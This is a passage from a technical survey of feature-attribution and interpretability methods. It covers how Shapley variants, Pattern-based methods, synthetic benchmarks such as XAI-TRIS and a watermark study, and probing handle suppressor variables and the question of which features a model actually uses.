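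Still, the label "true to the data" is too strong, because both versions average the model's output and neither formula contains the target. If a model predicts rain from lottery numbers, both versions give all the credit to the lottery numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that the two versions agree when all the features are independent. For instance, when a model computes the exclusive-or of two fair coins and returns 1, both versions give each coin ¼.

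### Reserving credit for informative features

Haufe and his co-workers propose a requirement that does refer to the target. A method has the *statistical association property* if a non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

score of Xj ≠ 0 ⇒ Xj and Y are not independent.

Every method with the property must give a suppressor a score of zero, but it can also give an informative feature a score of zero. The property does not limit the size of a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

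Wilming and colleagues worked out formulas for the scores that common methods give to a suppressor. In their example, X2 measures noise that is only partly correlated with the noise in X1. They assumed the best possible classifier, so no flaw in training could affect the scores. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the two noises were correlated. The same is true in the running example, where the scores are easy to calculate.

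| Method | What it measures | Result for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | 1 |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error when the weight becomes 0 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error after shuffling | 2 |
| Partial dependence | average output after overwriting x2 | rises by 1 for each unit of x2 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from 0 | slope added up along a line to the input | x2 |
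| LIME | slope of a simple model fitted near the input | proportional to the weight |
| Counterfactual | nearest input at which the decision changes | from (0, 1), x2 falls by ½ |
| Pattern | covariance with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | average output among cases with a given x2 | 0 for every x2 |
| FIRM | spread of those averages | 0 |

A small change in method can change a feature's score. One way to divide the explained variance among features is to refit the model for every subset of features and apply Shapley's formula. In the running example, this gives X2 a score of ¼, since X1 alone explains half of the variance and both features together explain all of it. If we instead multiply each feature's weight in the full model by its correlation with the target, X2 gets 0. Wilming and colleagues find the same difference in their example. Considering only the top-ranked features would not exclude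 suppressors either, because a suppressor can have the largest weight, as in the brain sensor data.

Anyone who equates use with functional dependence will see nothing wrong with the methods that credit X2. The model is x1 + x2, so its slope is 1 in both directions, and a score that reflects this is correct. On this view, how X2 relates to Y is a question about the world, which people should answer by studying the data.

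Haufe and colleagues reply that describing the function alone does not serve the purposes for which people want explanations. A radiologist may dismiss a good model after learning that it gives high importance to tissue unrelated to cancer, and a scientist may make a false discovery for the same reason. Both assume that a high score means the feature is linked to the target, even though the method may not guarantee this.

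This is a good argument against inferring a link to the target from scores that do not show one. But requiring the property of all scores goes too far. In the model that predicts rain from lottery numbers, those numbers would have to score zero, which would hide the model's fault, as the definitions of use that concern the target also do. The requirement would also mislead the developer Haufe and colleagues describe, who wants to keep every feature the model uses. They accept that no single explanation can meet every need, which suggests requiring the property only for claims about the target.

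The property is also awkward for exclusive-or, because each coin is independent of the target and a method with the property must therefore give both coins zero. The methods at the bottom of the table do this. They avoid crediting suppressors by scoring each feature on its own, and a coin on its own, like X2, carries no information about the target.

### Using causes to separate noise from evidence

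Martin and Haufe also conclude that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their *cc-Shapley* values, short for causal context Shapley, keep Shapley's averaging but change how the other features enter. They start from a conditional version with the target in place of the output. When feature Xj joins a set S of known features, the ordinary calculation credits it with

E[Y | Xj, S] − E[Y | S].

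Martin and Haufe replace this with

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Someone now sets the features in S, but still only observes the feature under study.

Their simulation of breakfast and diabetes assumes that 15% of patients have diabetes and that carbohydrate intake averages 60 units. Suppose a patient ate 40 units and has a glucose reading of 130. We can calculate from the equation for glucose and the spread of the noise that the chance of diabetes is about 18% given the reading alone, 15% given the breakfast alone, and 87% given both. The ordinary calculation therefore assigns about 37 percentage points to the reading and about 34 to the breakfast.

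cc-Shapley adds the breakfast to a glucose reading that someone has set to 130. This reading carries no information about the patient, so it cannot create a link between breakfast and diabetes. The chance of diabetes stays at 15% and the breakfast scores zero. The glucose score does not change, because nothing else in the example influences the breakfast, so setting the breakfast has the same effect as observing it. Martin and Haufe write that the information about the breakfast is "still used" but now counts towards the importance of glucose. This fits the view that the model takes breakfast into account without treating it as evidence.

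The drawback is that cc-Shapley loses completeness. In the diabetes example, the 34 points that the breakfast loses are not reassigned to any other feature. In the running example, cc-Shapley gives X1 a score of ½ at (0, 1) and 1 at (2, −1), and gives X2 zero in both cases, so half of the output at (0, 1) is not assigned to any feature.

Frye and colleagues get a similar result with *asymmetric* Shapley values. As Kumar and colleagues describe them, these values use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. In the running example, X2 influences X1, so X2 always joins first. X2 adds nothing when it joins, so X1 gets the whole difference.

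Unlike the scores above, both methods can distinguish the exclusive-or of two coin flips from the decryption of a message X1 with a key X2. The table gives the scores of X1 and X2 when the output is 1.

| Method | Two coins produce Y | A key encrypts Y |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional Shapley | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Asymmetric Shapley | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |
| cc-Shapley | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and 0 |

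cc-Shapley gives the coins nonzero scores even though each coin is independent of the target, so the method does not strictly have the statistical association property. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if the causal diagram contains no open path between it and the target. To derive the property from this, they assume that the data are faithful to the diagram, which is false for exclusive-or. Violating the property is an improvement here, because the coins do produce the target.

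The cc-Shapley method can also correct the sign of an informative feature's score. In another simulation, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. A higher body mass index raises the risk, but its ordinary Shapley values make it look protective, because it offers an alternative explanation for high blood sugar, as breakfast does. Its cc-Shapley values have the expected sign. Checking for the statistical association property would not have exposed this error, because body mass index is associated with diabetes.

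Besides a causal diagram, the method needs two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. More importantly for the question of use, the cc-Shapley formula contains the target but not the model's output. If two instruments record Y and a model reads only one, both score ½ when Y is 1. Both would still score ½ if the model read only the other instrument, or neither. So the method shows which features are relevant to diabetes, but it cannot show which ones a given model uses.

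### Features that guarantee the output

Logicians approach the question without reference to a population. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) defines a *sufficient reason* for a decision as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee it. As long as those features keep their values, changing the others cannot alter the decision, and dropping any feature from the set removes this guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them.

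In their example, a decision tree recommends a film that is 90 minutes long, has a rating of 0.85 and came out in 2005. The length and the rating together guarantee the recommendation, and so do the length and the year. The length is therefore necessary, while the rating and the year are relevant but not necessary. The tree also includes a test for whether a film is historical, but this is irrelevant to this recommendation.

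Capdevielle and Cifuentes also call a feature *useful* if the decision functionally depends on it. Necessity is similar but applies to a single input. A feature is necessary there exactly when some change to it alone would alter the decision. Relevance is broader than necessity. When a model computes "x1 or x2" and both features are 1, each is a sufficient reason by itself, so both are relevant and neither is necessary.

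These terms apply to the running example if every positive output counts as one decision and every negative output as the other. At (0, 1), neither value guarantees a positive output without the other, so both features are necessary. At (2, −1), x1 alone guarantees a positive output and X2 is irrelevant. The conditional Shapley values follow the same pattern, with ½ and ½ at (0, 1) and 1 and 0 at (2, −1). The marginal Shapley value of X2 at (2, −1) is −1, although no value of x2 that occurs would change the decision.

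*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) warns that a feature can have a large effect on a predicted number without affecting the decision based on that number. Suppose a bank refuses someone credit, and income and loan size have the highest importance scores. The scores do not show whether changing one of them would reverse the refusal, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail. The paper proposes listing the smallest sets of inputs whose change would alter the decision. If a bank's system flags a card payment made at a casino abroad, for example, the location might be one such set and the casino another.

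Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva went further and argued that Shapley values mislead people about relevance. This can happen even with a small invented model that predicts the number of follow-up visits. The model returns 1 for anyone who has had a certain operation. For everyone else, it returns 0 if they are under 50 and 4 if they are 50 or older. Half of the patients have had the operation, half are under 50, and the two are independent. For a 30-year-old patient who has had the operation, the model returns 1. The operation guarantees that output, so it is necessary and her age is irrelevant.

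The average output is 1.5. If the operation is added first, the expected output falls to 1, and adding her age then changes nothing. If her age is added first, the expected output falls to 0.5, and adding the operation then raises it to 1. The operation's contributions in the two orders are −½ and +½, which average to a Shapley value of 0. Her age contributes 0 and −1, which average to −½. The Shapley values therefore give all the credit to her age, which is irrelevant to her output, and none to the operation, the only feature that matters.

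*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several ways scores and relevance can disagree, and treats this combination as especially serious. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features, so such results do not depend on unusual outputs like 0, 1 and 4.

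One objection is that relevance and Shapley values answer different questions. The patient's output is half a visit below average. Learning her age can lower the expected output by a whole visit, so it makes some sense to say that her age explains the shortfall, but none to say that it is why her output is exactly 1. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva defend their definition of relevance as one that logicians have studied since the 1990s, and add that some of the failures are apparent from the classifier's function alone. This is a strong reason not to present Shapley values as a ranking of what a decision depended on, though it does not show that they are a bad measure of departures from the average.

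Relevance does not settle the dispute about suppressors, because in exclusive-or both inputs are necessary for every output, whether the inputs are two coins or a message and its key. Relevance also depends on which inputs count as possible. The file number in the clinic's model is useful because it changes the output for a recorded age of 201, but it is irrelevant to the output for any real patient.

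### What scores cannot reveal

Some limits apply to whole classes of scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) covers methods that are complete and *linear*, where linear means roughly that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients both qualify. The paper proves that, in the worst case, using these scores is no better than guessing when deciding between two claims about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

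A feature's importance score may not show whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose that a model has only one feature, x, which is spread evenly between −2 and 2. Model A returns x. Model B returns 2 + 3x when x is negative and 2 − x otherwise. Both models have an average output of 0, and both return 1 when x is 1. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the output minus the average output, so x gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But raising x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up a separate function of each feature.

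The theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions like B, which are made of straight pieces and behave differently near the input and further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the population used to compute the average must extend well beyond the neighbourhood of the input, since otherwise the average would carry information about the model's behaviour there. Under these assumptions, the paper reaches the same conclusion about using scores to detect reliance on spurious features and to advise people on how to change a decision. Running the two models at x = 1.1 would distinguish them, because A returns 1.1 and B returns 0.9.

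Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Shapley values have both, though some later papers suggest that the theorem rules this out. The theorem also does not explain the trouble with suppressors, because the running example is linear and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most methods describe linear models correctly. The scores in that example fully determine the function, yet people still disagree about whether the model uses X2.

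*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody would expect one number per feature to capture a very irregular function. It proves a different impossibility for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The running example gives a sense of the difficulty. At (0, 1) the output is 1, and with conditional averages it falls to 0 whether we remove x1, x2 or both. If each feature's score must equal the drop caused by removing that feature, both scores are 1. For the scores to add up as well, removing both features would have to lower the output by 2, but it lowers it by only 1. The paper instead scores groups of features. Giving the pair a single score of 1 fits the earlier suggestion that the decision is based on the pair when x1 is 0.

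In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly related, no importance ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to change between runs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. In their example of a credit model, income is the most important feature in about half of the training runs, and the ratio of debt to income is the most important in the other half.

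Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores over 25 or more trained models and reporting ties between equally informative features. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the target. But a person who was refused credit was assessed by only one of those models. If that model used her income but did not use her debt ratio, the average will still assign some importance to the debt ratio, even though it played no part in her refusal.

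## Controlled experiments with a known answer

Most of the models so far have had one-line formulas. An image classification network has thousands of inputs and far more weights, and nobody can tell what it depends on by reading the weights. Researchers therefore often test explanation methods for such networks on data they generate themselves. They choose which features carry information about the target, train a model, and compare the features that a method marks as important with the ones they chose.

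In these experiments, researchers know which features are related to the target in the data, but not which ones the model uses. The model may ignore some informative features and depend on uninformative ones. Most of these experiments therefore test whether a method finds features related to the target, which gives only indirect evidence about whether it finds the features the model uses.

### Planted signals

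*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023; first published in a journal in 2022) presents an early benchmark for suppressors. In its 8 by 8 pixel images, a signal that depends on the class appears as blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, and further noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner corresponds to X2 in the running example. It contains only noise, but the same distractor also contaminates the signal in the upper left, so a good classifier uses the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left.

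The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost always right at the highest strength. They scored each explanation method by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets more importance than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Shuffling tests and LIME, which fits a simple model near the input, levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, did moderately well. Pattern and FIRM, which depend on how the output varies with one feature at a time, came close to 1.

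Shuffling and LRP gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which has the signal but no distractor, than to the upper right, which has the distractor but no signal. Wilming and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly show how the classifier extracts the signal, not where the signal is. On the functional view of use, showing how the classifier extracts the signal counts as a success.

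*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Each of its datasets has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with T-shaped and L-shaped pieces like those in Tetris.

| Task | What distinguishes the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near one corner, or an L near the opposite corner |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes, but they scale the background noise instead of adding to it |
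| Moving shapes | a T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| Exclusive-or | both shapes appear in every image, either with the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or with opposite signs |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels share noise, so a pixel just outside a shape can help a model remove noise from a pixel inside it. The researchers tested 16 explanation methods on linear, fully connected and convolutional networks. They aimed for at least 80% test accuracy, and on the exclusive-or task the two non-linear networks reached 99.9% or more.

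Smoothed noise usually made the explanations worse. Two networks that solved a task about equally well could also produce very different explanations. On the moving shapes and exclusive-or tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a standard formula for finding edges in a picture. The filter has no access to the model, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method can show what the model uses.

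The exclusive-or task is also a problem for the definition behind the benchmark. Clark and colleagues state that their set of important pixels matches the definition of importance as statistical association with the target, but this is wrong for exclusive-or. The T is added in half of the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, so none of its pixels is associated with the class on its own, and the same is true of the L. Under a strict reading of the definition, every pixel in the image would be unimportant. They also allow features that are associated with the target "by construction". This is a sensible repair, but it makes importance depend on the designer's knowledge of how the data were generated instead of on frequencies in the data.

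### The watermark study

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a model that told horses from cars, and the heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The case became a standard example of how heat maps reveal what a model has learned. But a map might highlight a watermark even if the model had learned nothing from it. Clark and colleagues tested this possibility in *Feature salience* (February 2026).

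They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the *confounded* dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the *balanced* dataset, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third dataset none did. For each dataset, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data with five random starting points, and tested the networks on pictures from all three datasets. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

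| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

For comparison, someone who saw only whether a picture had a watermark would score 80% on the confounded data. In 64% of random pairs of one dog picture and one cat picture, only the dog picture has a watermark. In another 32%, both or neither do, and these ties count half. On the balanced data, the same person would do no better than chance.

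The score of the networks trained on confounded data falls from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark is no longer associated with dogs. The animals are no harder to recognise, since the networks trained on balanced data do equally well on both test sets. This is therefore strong evidence that the networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark. The drop is smaller when no pictures have watermarks, probably because removing the clue from every picture changes the ranking less. In the balanced test set, a cat with a watermark can rank above a dog without one.

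This test changes the world and not just the model's input, because the watermark is added to the picture before the network receives it and changes every pixel beneath it. The performance of the networks trained on balanced data holds steady, as it would whether they ignore the watermark or subtract it from the part of the picture it covers. The table can therefore show whether a network relies on the watermark as evidence about the animal, but not whether it uses the watermark to correct the pixels underneath.

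The networks trained without watermarks lose almost 3 points on balanced data and about 5 on confounded data, so their outputs depend on the watermarked pixels even though they learned nothing about watermarks in training. The larger loss on confounded data, where most of the watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the watermark happened to push their outputs towards "cat".

The researchers then made two versions of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heat maps for both using five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, regardless of which data the network had trained on.

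Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Between networks trained on confounded data and those trained on balanced data, the difference in training explained only 2% or 3%. The ratio differed in the expected direction, and the difference was statistically clear over many pictures but far too small to notice in a single map. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

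The maps also failed to highlight the absence of the watermark. Because the watermark always appeared in the same place, its absence indicated a cat as reliably as its presence indicated a dog. If importance followed information, that area should have stood out with or without the watermark for the networks trained on confounded data. But when the watermark was absent, the area got only average importance.

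Clark and colleagues argue that the maps mostly reflect how much a part of the picture stands out. To separate the effects of brightness and edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 1 meant the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, which is consistent with these methods being sensitive to edges.

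The formula for integrated gradients helps explain the reversal. For each pixel, the method adds up the slope along a line from a starting point to the input, then multiplies it by how much the pixel's value changed. If the starting point is all zeros, as it usually is, a pixel with the value 0 always gets zero importance. The method therefore favours a bright watermark under one colour code and disfavours it under the other.

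A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The scores of networks trained on these pictures fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when darkening and brightening no longer depended on the class, an even clearer sign that they relied on lightness. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Deconvolution did better, giving lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only for the networks that had learned to use it as a clue.

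The study covers one type of network and uses the explanation methods' default settings. If the outputs of all these networks depend on the watermarked pixels, then marking those pixels as important is not a mistake in the functional sense. The losses of the networks that had never seen a watermark are some evidence that they do. But that dependence would not explain why the maps are so similar when the networks rely on the watermark to such different degrees. A more direct check would be to add the watermark to a picture and measure how much each network's output changes, which takes two runs of each network and no explanation method.

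### Shuffling and removing features

Researchers often have no planted answer to check an explanation against, so they commonly judge it by its *faithfulness*. They remove or scramble the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs. A larger drop is supposed to indicate a better explanation.

In the running example, suppose that someone shuffles X2 among the cases and takes the sign of the output as the prediction. When x1 is 2 or −2, the sign is still right, because adding 1 or −1 cannot change it. When x1 is 0, the output is just the shuffled value, which is right half the time. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to

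½ · 100% + ½ · 50% = 75%.

Shuffling X1 lowers accuracy to 50%. By this test, the suppressor is half as important as the informative feature. Replacing x2 with 0 gives the same result if the model guesses whenever the output is 0. Training a new model without X2 also gives the same result.

Wilming and colleagues derived the general result for two features whose noise has correlation c. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the best classifier has weights α and −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²). Shuffling the suppressor raises the expected squared error by

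2α²c²s₁².

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, shuffling the suppressor raises the error by about 0.5, and shuffling the informative feature raises it by about 1.9. Explanation methods therefore score higher on a faithfulness test when they highlight suppressors.

The 25-point drop correctly describes the model, which works only if it receives the value of X2 that matches X1. But it would be wrong to infer from the drop that X2 carries information about the target, or that the model would do better on new data without X2.

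The watermark study also compares performance before and after a change, but it makes a different change. If someone redraws X2 in the world before X1 takes its value, the running example's model stays 100% accurate, because the noise in X1 changes too. Shuffling only the recorded values of X2 lowers accuracy, because they no longer match the noise in X1. If a model uses a watermark as evidence, its accuracy should drop in both tests, but if it uses the watermark only as a correction, its accuracy should drop only in the second. The second test is hard to carry out cleanly in photographs, because the same pixels show both the watermark and part of the picture beneath it.

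### Methods built to reject suppressors

Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which equals its covariance with the target when the model is fit by least squares. This explains both Pattern's success on the linear benchmark and its main weakness as a measure of use. If two instruments record the same flip of a fair coin and the model uses only the first, both readings still have a covariance of ¼ with the output, so Pattern gives them equal scores. The scores would be the same if the model used only the second.

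Pattern at least uses the model's output, so it still exposes the model that predicts rain from lottery numbers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* points out that a method that used the target instead would explain the task rather than the model.

One way to avoid crediting the ignored instrument is to combine two tests, one for association with the target and one for dependence of the model. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that pass both. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues cite work by Weichwald and others that sorts features into four groups in a similar way:

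| | The model depends on the feature | The model does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the target | informative and used (X1) | informative but unused (the ignored instrument) |
| Not associated with the target | suppressor (X2) | neither |

We learn more about use from this than from any single score. But the label "suppressor" is too narrow for its cell, which also contains each coin in exclusive-or and the lottery numbers. Training a new model without the feature would distinguish the lottery numbers from the other two, because removing them would not reduce accuracy. To tell the coins from the suppressor, we would still need to know how the data were generated.

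PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend Pattern from linear models to neural networks. They did well on the linear benchmark, but their maps for single images closely matched their averages over all images and barely resembled the image being explained. A map that hardly changes from one image to the next is a poor guide to what one output was based on. In *XAI-TRIS*, these two methods were the best on exclusive-or when both shapes were always in the same place, but did worse when the shapes moved.

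*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) proposes PatternGAM, a method for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. These curves can be misleading, although many people consider such models interpretable because they can look at them. In the running example, the curve for X2 is a straight line with a slope of 1, which suggests that X2 predicts Y. PatternGAM instead builds its scores from models of one feature at a time. This should reject suppressors, because in a well-fitted additive model, too, the average output does not vary with a feature unrelated to the target.

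Gjølbye and colleagues introduce PatternLocal, a method that is meant for any model and explains one input at a time. It first fits a linear approximation to the model near the input, as LIME does. It then applies the approximation's weights to real training cases, counting cases near the input more heavily, and scores each feature by its covariance with the result.

Their example adds a suppressor to a problem like exclusive-or. There are two independent signals s1 and s2 and a noise d, and the features are

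x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d.

The target is the sign of s1·s2, which a model can recover from (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). Where s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the slopes for x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 2 and 1, so a slope-based method gives the suppressor x3 a quarter of the total importance. But the covariance of x3 with x1 + 2x2 + x3 is zero, because it equals (1 − 2 + 1) times the variance of d. PatternLocal therefore scores the features in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0, which removes the noise feature but keeps the signal features x1 and x2, even though each alone is independent of the target.

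The proof has a gap because it is meant to hold for any neighbourhood around the input but uses the covariances of the whole population. Among cases close to the input, the features vary together much less, and the scores move back towards the slopes. The method therefore becomes more like LIME as the neighbourhood narrows. For example, if d has a variance of 1 and the weighting follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio becomes 7 : 11 : 2, and the suppressor gets a tenth of the total.

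On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the exclusive-or and moving-shapes tasks, except that edge filters did as well or better on moving shapes with smoothed noise. The researchers tuned any adjustable settings by comparing the methods' explanations with the known answer on separate images, using 200 trials for each combination of task and signal strength. This tuning is impossible for real scans, where the right explanation is unknown.

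They also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions, measuring how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance. PatternLocal scored 0.17, worse than integrated gradients at 0.10 and a Laplace filter at 0.13. When they counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.10, against 0.17 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, partly because PatternLocal scored whole patches of the image, which cannot follow a lesion's outline.

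*Whitening* addresses the problem before training by removing the correlations between features. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 explanation methods on small versions of the *XAI-TRIS* images. On average, three of the five made explanations for images with smoothed backgrounds nearly as good as those for images with independent noise. The gains varied widely across explanation methods and models.

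They also worked out the best weights for two features, one of them a suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features do not predict linearly, gave the suppressor a weight of 0. They note that this result does not extend to more than two features, and partial regression was among the least effective techniques on the images.

After partial regression, a model can give a suppressor zero weight even though the overall calculation still uses it. In the running example, the best linear prediction of X1 from X2 is −X2, which leaves X1 + X2 = Y. The best prediction of X2 from X1 is −½X1, which leaves X2 + ½X1 = ½(Y + X2). A model trained on these two new features needs only the first, so the second gets a weight of 0. But the preprocessing adds x1 and x2, as the model did before, so changing the recorded x2 from 1 to −1 still lowers the output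 by 2. A heat map that gives the second feature no importance is right about the new model, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the whole system uses X2.

### Does the definition decide the result?

An obvious objection to the benchmarks with planted signals is that their results follow from their definition of importance. They define it as association with the target, so methods that respond to the model's function are scored as wrong. Other benchmarks define importance differently. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the true importance of a feature by intervening on the model's input and measuring how the output changes. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built models and derives the correct scores from each model's formula relative to a baseline input. Applied to x1 + x2 with a baseline of zeros, the same idea gives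 correct scores at (0, 1) of 0 for X1 and 1 for X2. Pattern would fail by this standard, even though a method that gave these scores would fail by the association standard.

Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful to know, for example in debugging. They reply that studying a model without considering the distribution of its training data is not enough, because correlated features do not vary one at a time in normal operation. Like Haufe and colleagues, they also argue that people assume a highlighted feature is related to the target.

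It is uncertain how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, and suggest that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could act as suppressors in photographs. But Wilming and colleagues say the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate, and do not claim that their numbers hold in general.

Either way, the reply does not show that a method is wrong about the model when it highlights a suppressor. Because a model may use only some of the informative pixels, the benchmarks' designers chose measures that penalise a method little or not at all for omitting informative pixels. None of the measures penalises a method for highlighting an informative pixel that the model ignores, either. A method could therefore get a perfect score while omitting a suppressor that the model depends on and highlighting a copy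 of an informative pixel that the model does not use.

Wilming and colleagues also concede that a feature can help produce the target without being associated with it, but they consider such cancellation "rather irrelevant in practice". Exclusive-or is an example, and the same group later used it as one of the four tasks in *XAI-TRIS*.

The watermark study is less open to the objection because it compares networks that rely on the watermark to different degrees, and the drop in performance shows that difference without requiring a definition of importance. Its results would worry both sides of the dispute. An edge filter gives the same map for every model, so the more a method's maps resemble the filter's, the less they show about what a particular model uses.

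## Information present in a network and information it uses

Heat maps mark pixels or other inputs, but people also ask whether a network uses properties that no single input contains, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. A network can use such a property only through its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between input and output. Researchers often call these properties features too.

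### Probing

To test whether a layer of a network contains information about a property, researchers run the network on many labelled examples, record the layer's activations, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the property from them. Training the probe doesn't change the network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The speaker result matters for privacy, because anyone who obtained the activations could use them to work out who was speaking. But it doesn't show that the speaker's identity affects the model's output, let alone that it affects the output more than the speech sounds do.

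A probe is a separate program, and the network's later layers may ignore the information the probe detects. A probe would often succeed even on the raw input. In the running example, it could read X2 from the inputs before the model had computed anything. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the feature it is meant to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that detects word frequency. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truthfulness in a language model and found that the internal features most closely aligned with the probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

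The difference between having information and using it is easiest to see when a model makes a mistake. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on the final layer still found the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper describes such information as present but not used.

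That description depends on what counts as the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a language model scores every candidate before choosing the highest, and that the scores can contain information that the choice does not. Suppose candidate A always scores 10, while B scores 2 when B is right and 1 when it is wrong. Anyone who saw the scores could tell whether B is right, but the model chooses A either way.

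### Harding's criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the activations carry information about the property | a probe predicts the property on new examples |
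| Use | the network uses that information to perform its task | removing the information makes the output worse in an expected way |
| Misrepresentation | the activations can be wrong about the property | correcting them improves an output |

The test for use needs an edit that removes the information and nothing else. Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, where a plausible probe is one that extracts the information in a way the later layers could. If the edit affected only some of these probes, the network might still extract the information in another way, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it was unused. The edit must also leave the results of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise the network's output might get worse because the edit damaged something else.

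Removing the information must also make the output worse in the way we would expect if the model used it. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was", its predictions might be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had used the noun's number.

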